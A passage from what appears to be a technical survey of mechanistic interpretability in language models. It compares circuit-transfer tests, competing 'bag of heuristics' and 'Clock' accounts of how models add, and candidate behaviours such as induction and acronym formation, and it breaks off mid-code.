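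When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits looked very consistent, with the task's circuit covering a median of 89% of each example's own circuit. But switching off a task's circuit hurt performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers, belonged to all six circuits because nearly everything the model does depends on them.

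With individual MLP neurons as the components, the pattern reversed. Switching off a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than switching off another task's, but the task's circuit covered only 4% of each example's circuit. Removing IOI's neuron circuit, however, left accuracy unchanged, probably because attention heads do most of the computation for this task. A second method of scoring components gave the same overall contrast. But the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the first method's circuits for different tasks did (0.56).

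IOI and Colored Objects share 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium, but this overlap alone could mean that both tasks use general-purpose parts. The better evidence for a shared mechanism is that Merullo and colleagues repaired the model's performance on one task by making four heads behave as they do in the other. Researchers who report overlap between two tasks should also report it for an unrelated task.

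### Different circuits, one mechanism

Low overlap can be just as misleading. When connections are interchangeable, a pruning program has to keep some and drop the rest, and tiny differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps. Suppose a mechanism needs ten particular connections plus any ten of thirty interchangeable ones. Two searches will both find the ten essential connections and, by chance, about three of the same substitutes. They share 13 connections out of about 27 in total, an overlap of about 0.5, although the model used the same mechanism both times.

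Makou and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. Their prompts contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, so the correct continuation was the target. Four sets of prompts each used words from a single band of frequency in the training text, and a fifth set drew on all four bands. They ran the search three times for each set in each of five models, with fresh words each time, which gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

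Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.01 to 0.03. The connections found in only one band were substitutes that worked for any band, although this statistically reliable difference could easily be mistaken for specialisation. Of these connections, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of the three searches. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, adding such connections to the core that all the bands shared raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point.

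The team also swapped internal activations between prompts, both within and across bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time in both cases. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recite a memorised answer after another, and the tests found two mechanisms. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement again found different circuits that transferred broadly.

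The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Rai and colleagues also found that every pair of variants transferred both ways for repeated sequences, which is close to the task that Makou and colleagues used. The failures came from IOI and entity binding, where the variants changed the structure of the prompt as well as the words. Some of those failures may reflect an unlucky search, because the noise estimate covered the choice of test prompts but not repeated searches. However, circuits from repeated searches transferred to one another almost perfectly in Makou and colleagues' experiments, so unlucky searches probably explain few of the failures.

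The name-order result is still unsettled. Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one name order works on the other. Makou and colleagues' own study compared connections between components, so it wouldn't have detected two different signals travelling along the same connection.

Wang and colleagues found that exchanging the S-inhibition heads' outputs between the two name orders badly hurt performance. This could mean that the model uses a different mechanism for each order, but a single mechanism that passes along a position would have the same effect, because the swapped signal would point to the wrong name. We can distinguish these explanations by checking whether the answer changes to the name that the imported position indicates. If it does, the two orders share a code for position.

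*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several circuits for the same task that are all faithful and sparse but barely overlap. It finds no indispensable component even in an explanation of IOI with only three connections. If that is right, a list of heads and connections is one of many adequate lists, and a researcher can hope to establish only the sequence of steps and the information that passes between them.

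### When to narrow, split or drop a behaviour

Two variants belong to one behaviour if each one's circuit works on the other's prompts and if signals that carry the same information are interchangeable between them. Overlap between diagrams is neither necessary nor sufficient. The tests support the following decisions:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The circuits look different, but they transfer both ways and swaps work | Keep one behaviour and describe the steps, not the connections |
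| Failures cluster in inputs that a person can describe | Narrow the definition to exclude them, and state the exclusion |
| Neither circuit transfers, by more than repeated searches vary | Split the behaviour |
| Only one circuit transfers | Match the circuits for size and test again; if the result holds, start with the narrower variant |
| The spread stays wide under every grouping, or each new template needs a new circuit | Drop the behaviour, or study it as a possible bag of heuristics |

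Circuit size matters in the fourth case because a larger circuit may transfer simply by including more of the model. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits for rarer words were bigger and scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Testing with every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, can raise accuracy by as much as 85 points and hide the differences.

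Narrowing the behaviour is legitimate when the researcher can state the boundary without looking at the model's answers, as in "two people, each with a single-token name, and only the giver mentioned twice". Keeping only the prompts that GPT-2 gets right isn't legitimate, because it removes the evidence against the explanation. Franco and colleagues traced only correct answers, which suits a study of how the model succeeds but can't explain the Lisa and Katie case. By contrast, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses IOI because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong.

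If a researcher splits a behaviour into enough groups, every prompt has its own circuit and the explanation covers nothing else. The researcher should therefore choose the groups on one set of prompts, test them on another, and compare them with random groups of the same size. They should also re-estimate importance for each group. If IOI sentences come up 18 times per million tokens, as in the invented count earlier, and the two name orders are equally common, a mechanism that serves only one order has nine occurrences per million tokens to justify its capacity. The model is therefore more likely to share most of the machinery between the two orders and vary only what it must.

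Under these rules, IOI in GPT-2 small would count as one behaviour at the level of heads, limited to stories in which only the giver's name repeats. Name order would remain a possible split until somebody runs the transfer test, and the romantic objects and the difficult names would count as cases that the circuit doesn't yet explain.

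## Telling an algorithm from a bag of heuristics: the case of addition

Addition looks ideal for reverse-engineering. It has a short, familiar procedure, and researchers can generate as many prompts as they like. Several open models also store every number up to a few hundred as one token, so the whole answer is a single prediction. Yet two studies of nearly the same models describe their findings in opposite terms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a bag of heuristics, while *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports an algorithm. Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with very similar 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

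A model that receives "226" as one token is unlikely to add by the method taught in schools, because that method works through the digits one column at a time and the model gets no separate digits. The question is whether it uses some other short procedure or none at all.

### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues used four-token prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", for the four basic operations. They kept only the prompts the model answered correctly and studied Llama3-8B most closely. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. The resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

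The 96% figure comes from dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, then rescaling so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged out scores 0. It isn't the share of problems the circuit gets right, because a circuit could score well and still rank a wrong number slightly above the right one.

The team then looked inside the MLP layers. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

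$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\, v_n,$$

where $a_n(h)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, so the team treated the four operations as four circuits.

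To match a neuron to a rule about the result, they went through these steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands.
2. Multiply $v_n$ by the model's output matrix to see which numbers the neuron makes more likely.
3. For each pair, multiply the activation by the neuron's effect on the logit of the right answer.
4. Take the prompts with the highest products and compare them with the prompts that the rule covers. If the overlap exceeds 0.6, the neuron counts as implementing the rule.

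The activations alone are enough to match a neuron to a rule about a single operand. A rule can be that an operand or the result falls within a range, leaves a certain remainder, or has a certain pattern of digits. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. With this method, the team matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

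The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers drew up the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and because a threshold of 0.6 is stricter for some rules than for others. In a random selection of prompts, for example, about half have an even first operand, but only about a tenth have an answer that ends in 5.

The ablation tests are better evidence. When the team switched off all the neurons that matched one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts covered by the rule, and by less on other prompts. They then chose neurons separately for each prompt, using only the rules that should apply to its operands and result. Switching these off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons that matched other rules.

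The model's mistakes were harder to explain. The neurons gave the right answer a somewhat smaller total boost on problems the model got wrong. Missing rules weren't the cause, because those problems had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right.

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, as a later solution did in the urn experiments. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, when it was first good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign of a different mechanism earlier in training.

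### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how the models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to its representations, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. They found that the value along one direction in the model's representation grew roughly linearly with the number.

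They combined these patterns into a generalised helix. The representation of a number $a$ is a matrix $C$ applied to nine values:

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big].$$

Each period works like a clock face with $T$ hours. The number 36 is at 6 on the clock with ten hours and at 1 on the clock with five. To add two numbers, the Clock algorithm adds their angles on every clock. For 36 + 59 the steps are:

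| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is near 95 |

The periods of 100 and the line would be enough if the model's numbers were exact. The shorter periods help because they aren't. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the same point for small transformers that add on a clock: with one circle, the numbers next to the right answer score almost as high as the answer itself, so the network uses several circles at once. Suppose the model scores each candidate $c$ by

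$$\sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi(c-95)}{T}.$$

Using only the period of 100, the score is 1 for 95 and 0.998 for 94, so a little noise could reverse their order. With all four periods, 95 scores 4 and 94 scores 1.12. The numbers with the closest scores to 95 are now 85 and 105, at 3.81, and 195, which ties with it until the line is included. If a model worked this way, with about equal weight on each period, we would expect many of its mistakes to be off by exactly ten. This is compatible with the errors that *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes as typical, where a single digit is wrong.

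To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the point on the fitted helix for a different number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the new right answer. For comparison, they patched in the model's full state for that other number, and also a fit of the same size from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most without assuming any waves.

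| Task | Full state | Generic fit | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ for $x$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

On addition, a helix fit using nine values recovered 86% of the effect of the full state, while the best generic fit using nine values recovered 73%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But the helix did worse than the generic fit on the last three tasks. Its shortfall on $x - a = 0$ is especially informative because the model only has to repeat $a$ there. GPT-J's representation of a number evidently contains something useful that the helix doesn't capture.

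The team then traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a prediction. Of the 448 heads, 20 accounted for 84% of the combined effect of all the heads. At some layers, the nine-number helix for $a+b$ described the last position better than a generic 27-dimensional fit.

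The missing step is the addition itself. Adding angles requires an identity such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where the model computes it. They had good evidence for what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but the part in between is a hypothesis.

### One mechanism at two levels

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron that responds to a wave also appears to follow a rule. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$, where $s$ is the sum, and it fires when this exceeds 0.5. It fires for sums that end in 4, 5 or 6. A neuron with the same threshold but a period of 100, centred on 65, would fire for sums from 49 to 81 and from 149 to 181. A researcher who tested only sums below 100 would conclude that the second neuron follows a range rule.

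Ablating rule types cannot distinguish the accounts either. Removing a neuron that fires for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6 reduces accuracy most on those sums, whether the neuron is an isolated rule or one position on a clock.

The accounts differ on whether the rules are related. In a Clock, the neurons with the same period must together cover the whole circle, and each must push the output in the direction that fits its own position, so someone who knew most of them could predict the rest. In a bag of heuristics, each rule is there because it reduced the loss in training, and knowing 199 rules would be little help in predicting the 200th. Both teams allowed for the other view. Nikankin and colleagues agreed that Fourier features exist but considered them part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accepted that the Clock could be one of several methods working together, especially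 in Llama, where the helix for $a+b$ had less effect.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the rules are related. The researchers studied Llama-3.1-8B on sums and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", searching for small subspaces that they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number of months worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower and the result had appeared, so this MLP does much of the combining of the two inputs.

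Only 28 of the layer's neurons, about 0.2%, wrote strongly to the subspace for the sum. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group fired at its own period and wrote to the directions that encode it. Within a group, the neurons' outputs added up to an arrow that pointed at the right position on the clock. Two of the 28 dealt with whether the sum was odd or even, and switching off just those two moved probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

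A list of rules would describe each of these neurons correctly but miss that they fit together, so the Clock is the better description, at least in this layer. Llama's MLP neurons might also do the multiplication in the identity above, since each multiplies two separate readings of the input. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one reading for each of the two numbers. On plain sums, both readings mixed the two numbers, so the computation remains unclear.

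The 28 neurons are in only one layer. The study probably missed some long-period neurons, because the small loss when the 28 worked alone came mostly from sums of two large numbers. The researchers could steer the model to a chosen sum by changing its position on the clocks, but only by making the signal ten times stronger than normal. They suggest that these features alone may not override what later layers compute.

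### Why waves are not enough

Periodic patterns in a model's representation of numbers don't show that the model uses those patterns to calculate. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text, which involve no model.

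Several networks of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens, differed in how well a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance, even though it had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer. Its average vector differed by last digit, but the vectors for each digit varied too much for the classifier to tell the digits apart.

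Feucht and colleagues found a related case in which a model's representation suggests the wrong algorithm. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 into February. It also arranges the months in a circle, but it doesn't use that circle when it combines the two numbers. When the researchers transferred the result from a months question into an ordinary sum, the model gave either the predicted number or a number exactly 100 too high in over 60% of cases. The errors of 100 fit a clock with a period of 100.

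### An experiment to separate the accounts

Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to a decisive test by modelling the neurons in GPT-J. They replaced the input to each of the most important 1% of neurons, which were enough to complete 80% of prompts, with a fitted sum of waves. This kept roughly 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

The fit was very flexible, however. For each of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the formula allows a linear term and four waves, and each wave has its own strength and position, which makes 27 adjustable numbers per neuron. Such a fit shows that waves can describe each neuron, but it doesn't require the neurons to be coordinated.

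A fairer experiment would give both accounts the same number of adjustable values. For the Clock, the researcher would replace each neuron's activation with waves at a few shared periods. For the bag of heuristics, they would replace it with the neuron's average activation on the prompts its rule covers, and its average on all other prompts. They would fit both versions on some pairs of operands and count how many sums the model still gets right on the rest. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but didn't replace their activations in this way.

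The researcher should also do the reverse and remove only the waves. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports both tests on small models trained on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Five Fourier components, plus the average activation, were enough to preserve the model's solution, and the model did not perform well without them. If a language model can still add with the waves removed, it must be using something else as well.

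Moving the internal sum forward by one on every clock and on the line would test coordination directly. If the Clock account is right, the answer should go up by one for almost every pair of operands, but if the model uses a bag of unrelated rules, the answer should change for only some pairs.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how parallel heuristics can together form a procedure. Its researchers used transcoders, the auxiliary networks described earlier, to trace how the model computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is "near 92". Another has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and determines that the sum "ends in 5". The model combines the two results to get 95.

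Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column, and its estimate of size changed little. But when they suppressed the features for 9, the model answered 91, when by the same logic it should have answered 92.

There is a mathematical reason for the intermediate features. If a neuron's input is a separate contribution from each operand, $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, then

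$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A neuron that fires only when its input is positive can't fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also firing for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs intermediate features, such as one for a particular pair of last digits.

The two pathways are easy to write as a program:

```python
def add(a, b):
    near = rough_sum(a, b)           # off by less than 5
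    last = TABLE[a % 10][b % 10]     # 100 stored digits
    return min(range(last, 200, 10), key=lambda n: abs(n - near))
```

The estimate determines the carry, because 95 is closer to 92 than 85 is. Other work also separates the carry from the digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and its interventions suggest that a different mechanism handles carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats the carry as a continuous quantity that the model rounds, with some noise.

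If all sums went through these two steps, it would be fair to call the program a simple algorithm, even though it contains a table and an approximation. But `rough_sum` hides a lot of computation. In a smaller 18-layer model, Anthropic found 2,931 features that were prominent on two-digit sums. Some of Haiku's features also respond to results that begin with certain digits, a pattern that waves can't describe. Anthropic concluded that its findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, and that the Clock may describe the same calculations in terms of representations.

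Haiku's explanation didn't help identify its method. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, as a school textbook would. So a researcher can't use a model's explanation to decide which mechanism it has.

### Symbols, words and code

A general procedure for addition should work wherever a sum comes up, so several researchers have tested whether the same neurons are used for addition in different kinds of text. In Haiku, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model can work out the year from the volume number and the year the journal began. When Anthropic replaced this feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

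Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models. They ranked neurons separately for each format and selected those near the top in all three. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer in the later MLP layers were enough for nearly full performance, as long as the earlier layers and the attention heads stayed intact. Switching off the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

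A model can still do better in one format than another. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplications written as plain symbols, 97% written as code and 65% written as word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication.

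They conclude that the formats share a circuit, which is in a different state when the model fails. But the copied activations may have contained the right answer, since both runs had the same operands and these neurons act at the last position in the second half of the model, where the answer is already forming. In that case, the model expresses the result the same way across formats but might still compute it differently.

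The labels were much less stable than the neurons. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched the same families of rules in all three formats, though the figure for addition was 53.9%. This was still far more agreement than chance would produce, partly because one neuron can match several families. But if a neuron has the same function in a sum and in a line of code while its label changes, the label probably isn't the best description of that function. This counts against treating each rule as a separate part of the mechanism.

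The size of the numbers may be a more important boundary than the format. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) converted GPT-NeoX-20B's internal state into a prediction after each of its 44 layers. The right answer could appear as early as layer 26 for small sums, but around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may handle easy and hard sums differently. A researcher could check this with the transfer tests used on IOI before treating all sums as one behaviour.

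### Signs of each kind of mechanism

Small models trained only on arithmetic show what a clean algorithm looks like inside a network. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model learned modular addition, and the inputs to its neurons matched a predicted sum of two cosines almost perfectly. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds six-digit numbers, then copied its weights into a larger model. After further training, the larger model used the copied circuit for both addition and subtraction.

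Language models are less tidy, and their results on the same tests are mixed:

| Test | One algorithm | Bag of heuristics | Addition in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace activations with a formula that all the parts share | Performance survives, even on new inputs | Much of it disappears | About 75% survives in GPT-J, with a separate fit for each neuron |
| Change an intermediate value | The answer changes as predicted on almost all inputs | It changes on only some inputs | Over 60% of transfers from months to sums work in Llama |
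| Remove one part | Errors follow from the missing step | Errors stay within the inputs that one rule covers | Both patterns occur |
| Compare the parts with each other | A few values predict them all | Each needs its own description | Coordinated in layer 18 of Llama, unclear elsewhere |
| Use a wider range of inputs | The description stays the same length | The list of rules grows | Larger numbers cause more errors, for reasons that are not clear |

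The first two tests deserve the most weight because they let a researcher state a precise prediction in advance and be wrong. Gradual learning is only a weak sign of a bag of heuristics, since the German-text circuit in Pythia also developed gradually. High faithfulness and a small number of important neurons don't distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found both in what they called a bag, and Feucht and colleagues isolated just 28 neurons in what looks like part of a Clock algorithm.

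This evidence suggests that these models add using a partly coordinated set of approximate calculations. The Clock explains the way many of these calculations fit together. The list of heuristics better describes what the Clock leaves out, particularly for multiplication and division, where the helix did poorly.

### Choosing tasks like addition

A short program can do addition, but partial answers also reduce a model's loss substantially. Suppose there are 100 equally likely results. A model that assigns them all equal probability has a loss of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. Correctly predicting whether the result is odd or even reduces the loss by 1 bit, predicting its last digit reduces it by 3.3, and predicting which block of ten it falls in reduces it by another 3.3. Each rule lowers the loss even if the model never learns the others, so the loss-complexity curve has no single sharp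 bend.

By contrast, knowing all but one of the relevant bits in a string does not help to predict their parity. IOI is closer to parity, since its first step helps little without the later ones.

Before choosing a similar task, a researcher can list the partial answers and use the earlier competing-rules score to estimate how much each one helps. Multiplication, percentages and unit conversions are likely to resemble addition, because knowing either the rough size of the answer or its last digit is useful on its own. For such tasks, an obvious program for solving the task is weak evidence that the model has a readable mechanism.

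An explanation of addition in Llama 3 may not apply to a model whose tokeniser splits numbers differently. Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch and found that when numbers were spread over several tokens, the models had to solve modular sums, which led to circular representations. When each number was a single token, the representations they learned depended on the optimiser and on chance. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with one token per digit might work differently from the ones they studied.

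Studying a narrower behaviour often makes sense. "Add two numbers" covers an estimate of size, the last digit and the carry, while "get the last digit of the sum right" has ten possible answers and only 100 pairs of last digits to check. The months question is also a good choice, though it looks more complicated, because its intermediate sum never appears in the text. A researcher can therefore transfer that sum to a different prompt and check whether the model outputs "14". For the months questions that Llama answered wrongly, this test recovered the right sum 63% of the time, so many of the errors occur in the later step that turns a number into a month.

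## Candidate behaviours compared on all the criteria

A behaviour can do very well on one criterion and badly on another, as addition does. Four more candidates cover most of the range: continuing a repeated sequence, forming a three-letter acronym, choosing "is" or "was", and recalling a fact about a named person. For each, a researcher would count how often it occurs, write down the short program that could produce it and the strongest alternative, find the smallest model that can do it, and ask how many mechanisms are involved.

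### Continuing a repeated sequence

This behaviour, called induction, has the shortest program of the four:

```python
def induction(tokens):
    for i in range(len(tokens) - 2, -1, -1):
        if tokens[i] == tokens[-1]:
            return tokens[i + 1]
```

Redwood Research gives long names as a common use of copying. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Tchaikovsky" into four tokens, so when the name appears again, a model can predict the later tokens by copying them from the first mention.

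The strongest competing rule is to predict whatever usually follows the current token across the training text. A model can guess "the" after "of" without looking back. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) gives counts that help separate the two rules. In passages of 2,048 tokens, 20–23% of tokens in the open corpus FineWeb-Edu complete a pair that appeared earlier in the same passage, compared with 41–44% in an openly licensed part of the Pile. The shares fall to about 2% and 4% when counting only pairs that occur at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens. So roughly nine in ten repeats involve pairs common enough that general statistics can help predict them. The rest still amount to between 17,000 and 43,000 per million tokens.

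*Zoology* (2023) had earlier used the same cut-off and reported 6.4% for the Pile. The later count left out several collections of books and subtitles, about a quarter of the original data, which may explain some of the gap. Even for a behaviour this common, the estimate varies almost fourfold with the choice of corpus. *Zoology* also measures the loss at stake by comparing the log-probabilities that attention and convolution models give these tokens. Both counts miss looser repeats, such as a pair with one word replaced by a synonym.

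Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much repetition a model needs to form induction heads. They generated training text from real word-pair statistics, controlling the share of tokens that had already appeared in the passage (frequency) and how often such a token had the same successor as before (reliability). They trained 60 two-layer models, each with 50 million parameters, on different combinations of the two.

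Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 90%, but never when the frequency was 90% and the reliability 10%, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This supports defining importance as frequency times the loss saved, since copying reduces the loss only a little when the copied token is right one time in ten.

To find the heads, researchers give a model 50 random tokens twice over. They then measure how strongly each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed its first appearance. In practice a model needs at least two layers, because the second head reads what the first one wrote. Aoyama and colleagues found induction heads in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and size made no significant difference to when the heads formed. The number of training tokens at that point was about

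$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of passages in each training batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. For the Pythia models, with $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, this gives about 800 million tokens out of 300 billion.

According to the formula, a batch four times as large raises $N$ about 2.4 times. This contradicts the theory of skills ranked by use, which predicts that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, whatever the batch size. The theory also predicts that models learn more frequent skills sooner. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of passages that contained a repeated pair, the heads became stronger but did not form significantly earlier. When only 30% of passages contained one, no heads formed.

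Induction probably comes from one mechanism, because in the transfer tests on repeated sequences described earlier, the circuit found for each variant also worked on all the others. The main danger is assuming that an explanation of copying also explains how larger models learn a task from examples, where induction heads matter much less. Induction is still the best of the four candidates for a first project.

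### Forming a three-letter acronym

Acronyms are much rarer. *GLADIS* (Chen, 2023) presents 160 million sentences with acronyms, drawn from the Pile, and a dictionary of 6.4 million full forms. If the Pile has about 300 billion tokens, there are roughly 530 of these sentences per million tokens. That is too high for the behaviour, because many of the sentences must use an acronym without spelling it out first. If each full form appeared just once, the rate would be about 21 per million, but this is also rough because part of the dictionary comes from other sources. A sensible guess is between 20 and 500 per million for acronyms of all lengths.

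Predicting an acronym correctly reduces the loss a lot, however. A model that guessed evenly among the 26 letters would have a loss of $3 \times \log_2 26 \approx 14$ bits on a three-letter acronym.

To predict an acronym, the program takes the first letter of each capitalised word. The strongest alternative explanation is memory, since a model that has often seen "Central Processing Unit (CPU)" doesn't need to work out the letters. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, ruled this out with 800 prompts made from random nouns, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (". They scored GPT-2 small by the logit of the right letter minus that of the best wrong capital letter. The average was 2.22, which corresponds to odds of about nine to one for the right letter over the wrong one.

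Activation patching led them to a circuit of eight attention heads out of 144:

- Four "letter mover" heads do most of the work. They attend to the capital letter of the word whose turn it is and copy that letter to the output.
- Three heads in early layers pass information from each word to the next.
- One head in the middle of the model carries that information to the position where the next letter will appear.

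The letter movers mainly use the letter just written to find the next word. When the team replaced every other head's output with its average, the circuit performed as well as the full model or slightly better. For the third letter, restoring a single letter mover raised the logit difference from about −1 to 2. The team also confirmed the copying from the weights alone, which showed that the four heads together turn a capital letter with a space before it into the same letter without the space.

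The first letter has no earlier letter as a cue, so the model needs another way to identify the first word. GPT-2 adds a position signal to every token, but swapping this signal between the first and third words changed almost nothing. The model seems to get position from attention to the start of the text, which tends to weaken as a passage goes on. When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped those attention values as well, the average prediction moved from the first word's letter to the third's. This use of attention would be hard to predict from the Python program.

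Nanda's criterion of a single-token answer would have wrongly excluded this task. The same four heads were important for all three letters, although the cues they used differed. Having three outputs also helped, because the team could corrupt an earlier letter and see the effect on the next one.

The token requirements limit the result more. Every noun had to split after its capital letter, as in "C" + "ane", and only 381 of 6,775 common nouns did. Every acronym had to split into three single letters, as 2,740 of the 17,576 possible combinations did. The heads therefore copied letters that were already separate tokens. Many common words are single tokens in GPT-2, and for those the model needs information about their spelling. The team found that MLP layers didn't matter for the task, but this may hold only for their prompts.

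The averages also came from the acronym prompts themselves, so the circuit explains which letter the model writes but may not explain why it writes a letter at all.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied acronyms of whole words in an 18-layer model. After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model wrote "DAG" as one token. Using transcoders, the researchers traced three paths to this answer, one from each remaining word. Features for "Digital" and "Analytics" led to features for saying a D or an A in the right place, then to a feature for "DA" and finally to the answer. Other features represented being in the middle of an acronym. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model found the right words, which is the part that García-Carrasco and colleagues explain best.

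Producing acronyms probably involves two or three mechanisms: copying separate letters, spelling whole words, and remembering well-known acronyms. Acronyms are still a good candidate if the definition specifies how the words and the answer split into tokens.

### Choosing "is" or "was"

In the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American prose from 1961, "is" and "was" each make up about 1% of the text, which gives roughly 20,000 choices between them per million words. If the two were equally likely each time, choosing correctly would save 20,000 bits per million words. Acronyms would save about 7,000 bits per million tokens at the top of the estimated range. Ranking the candidates by importance alone would therefore favour tense.

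The trouble is the program:

```python
def be(text):
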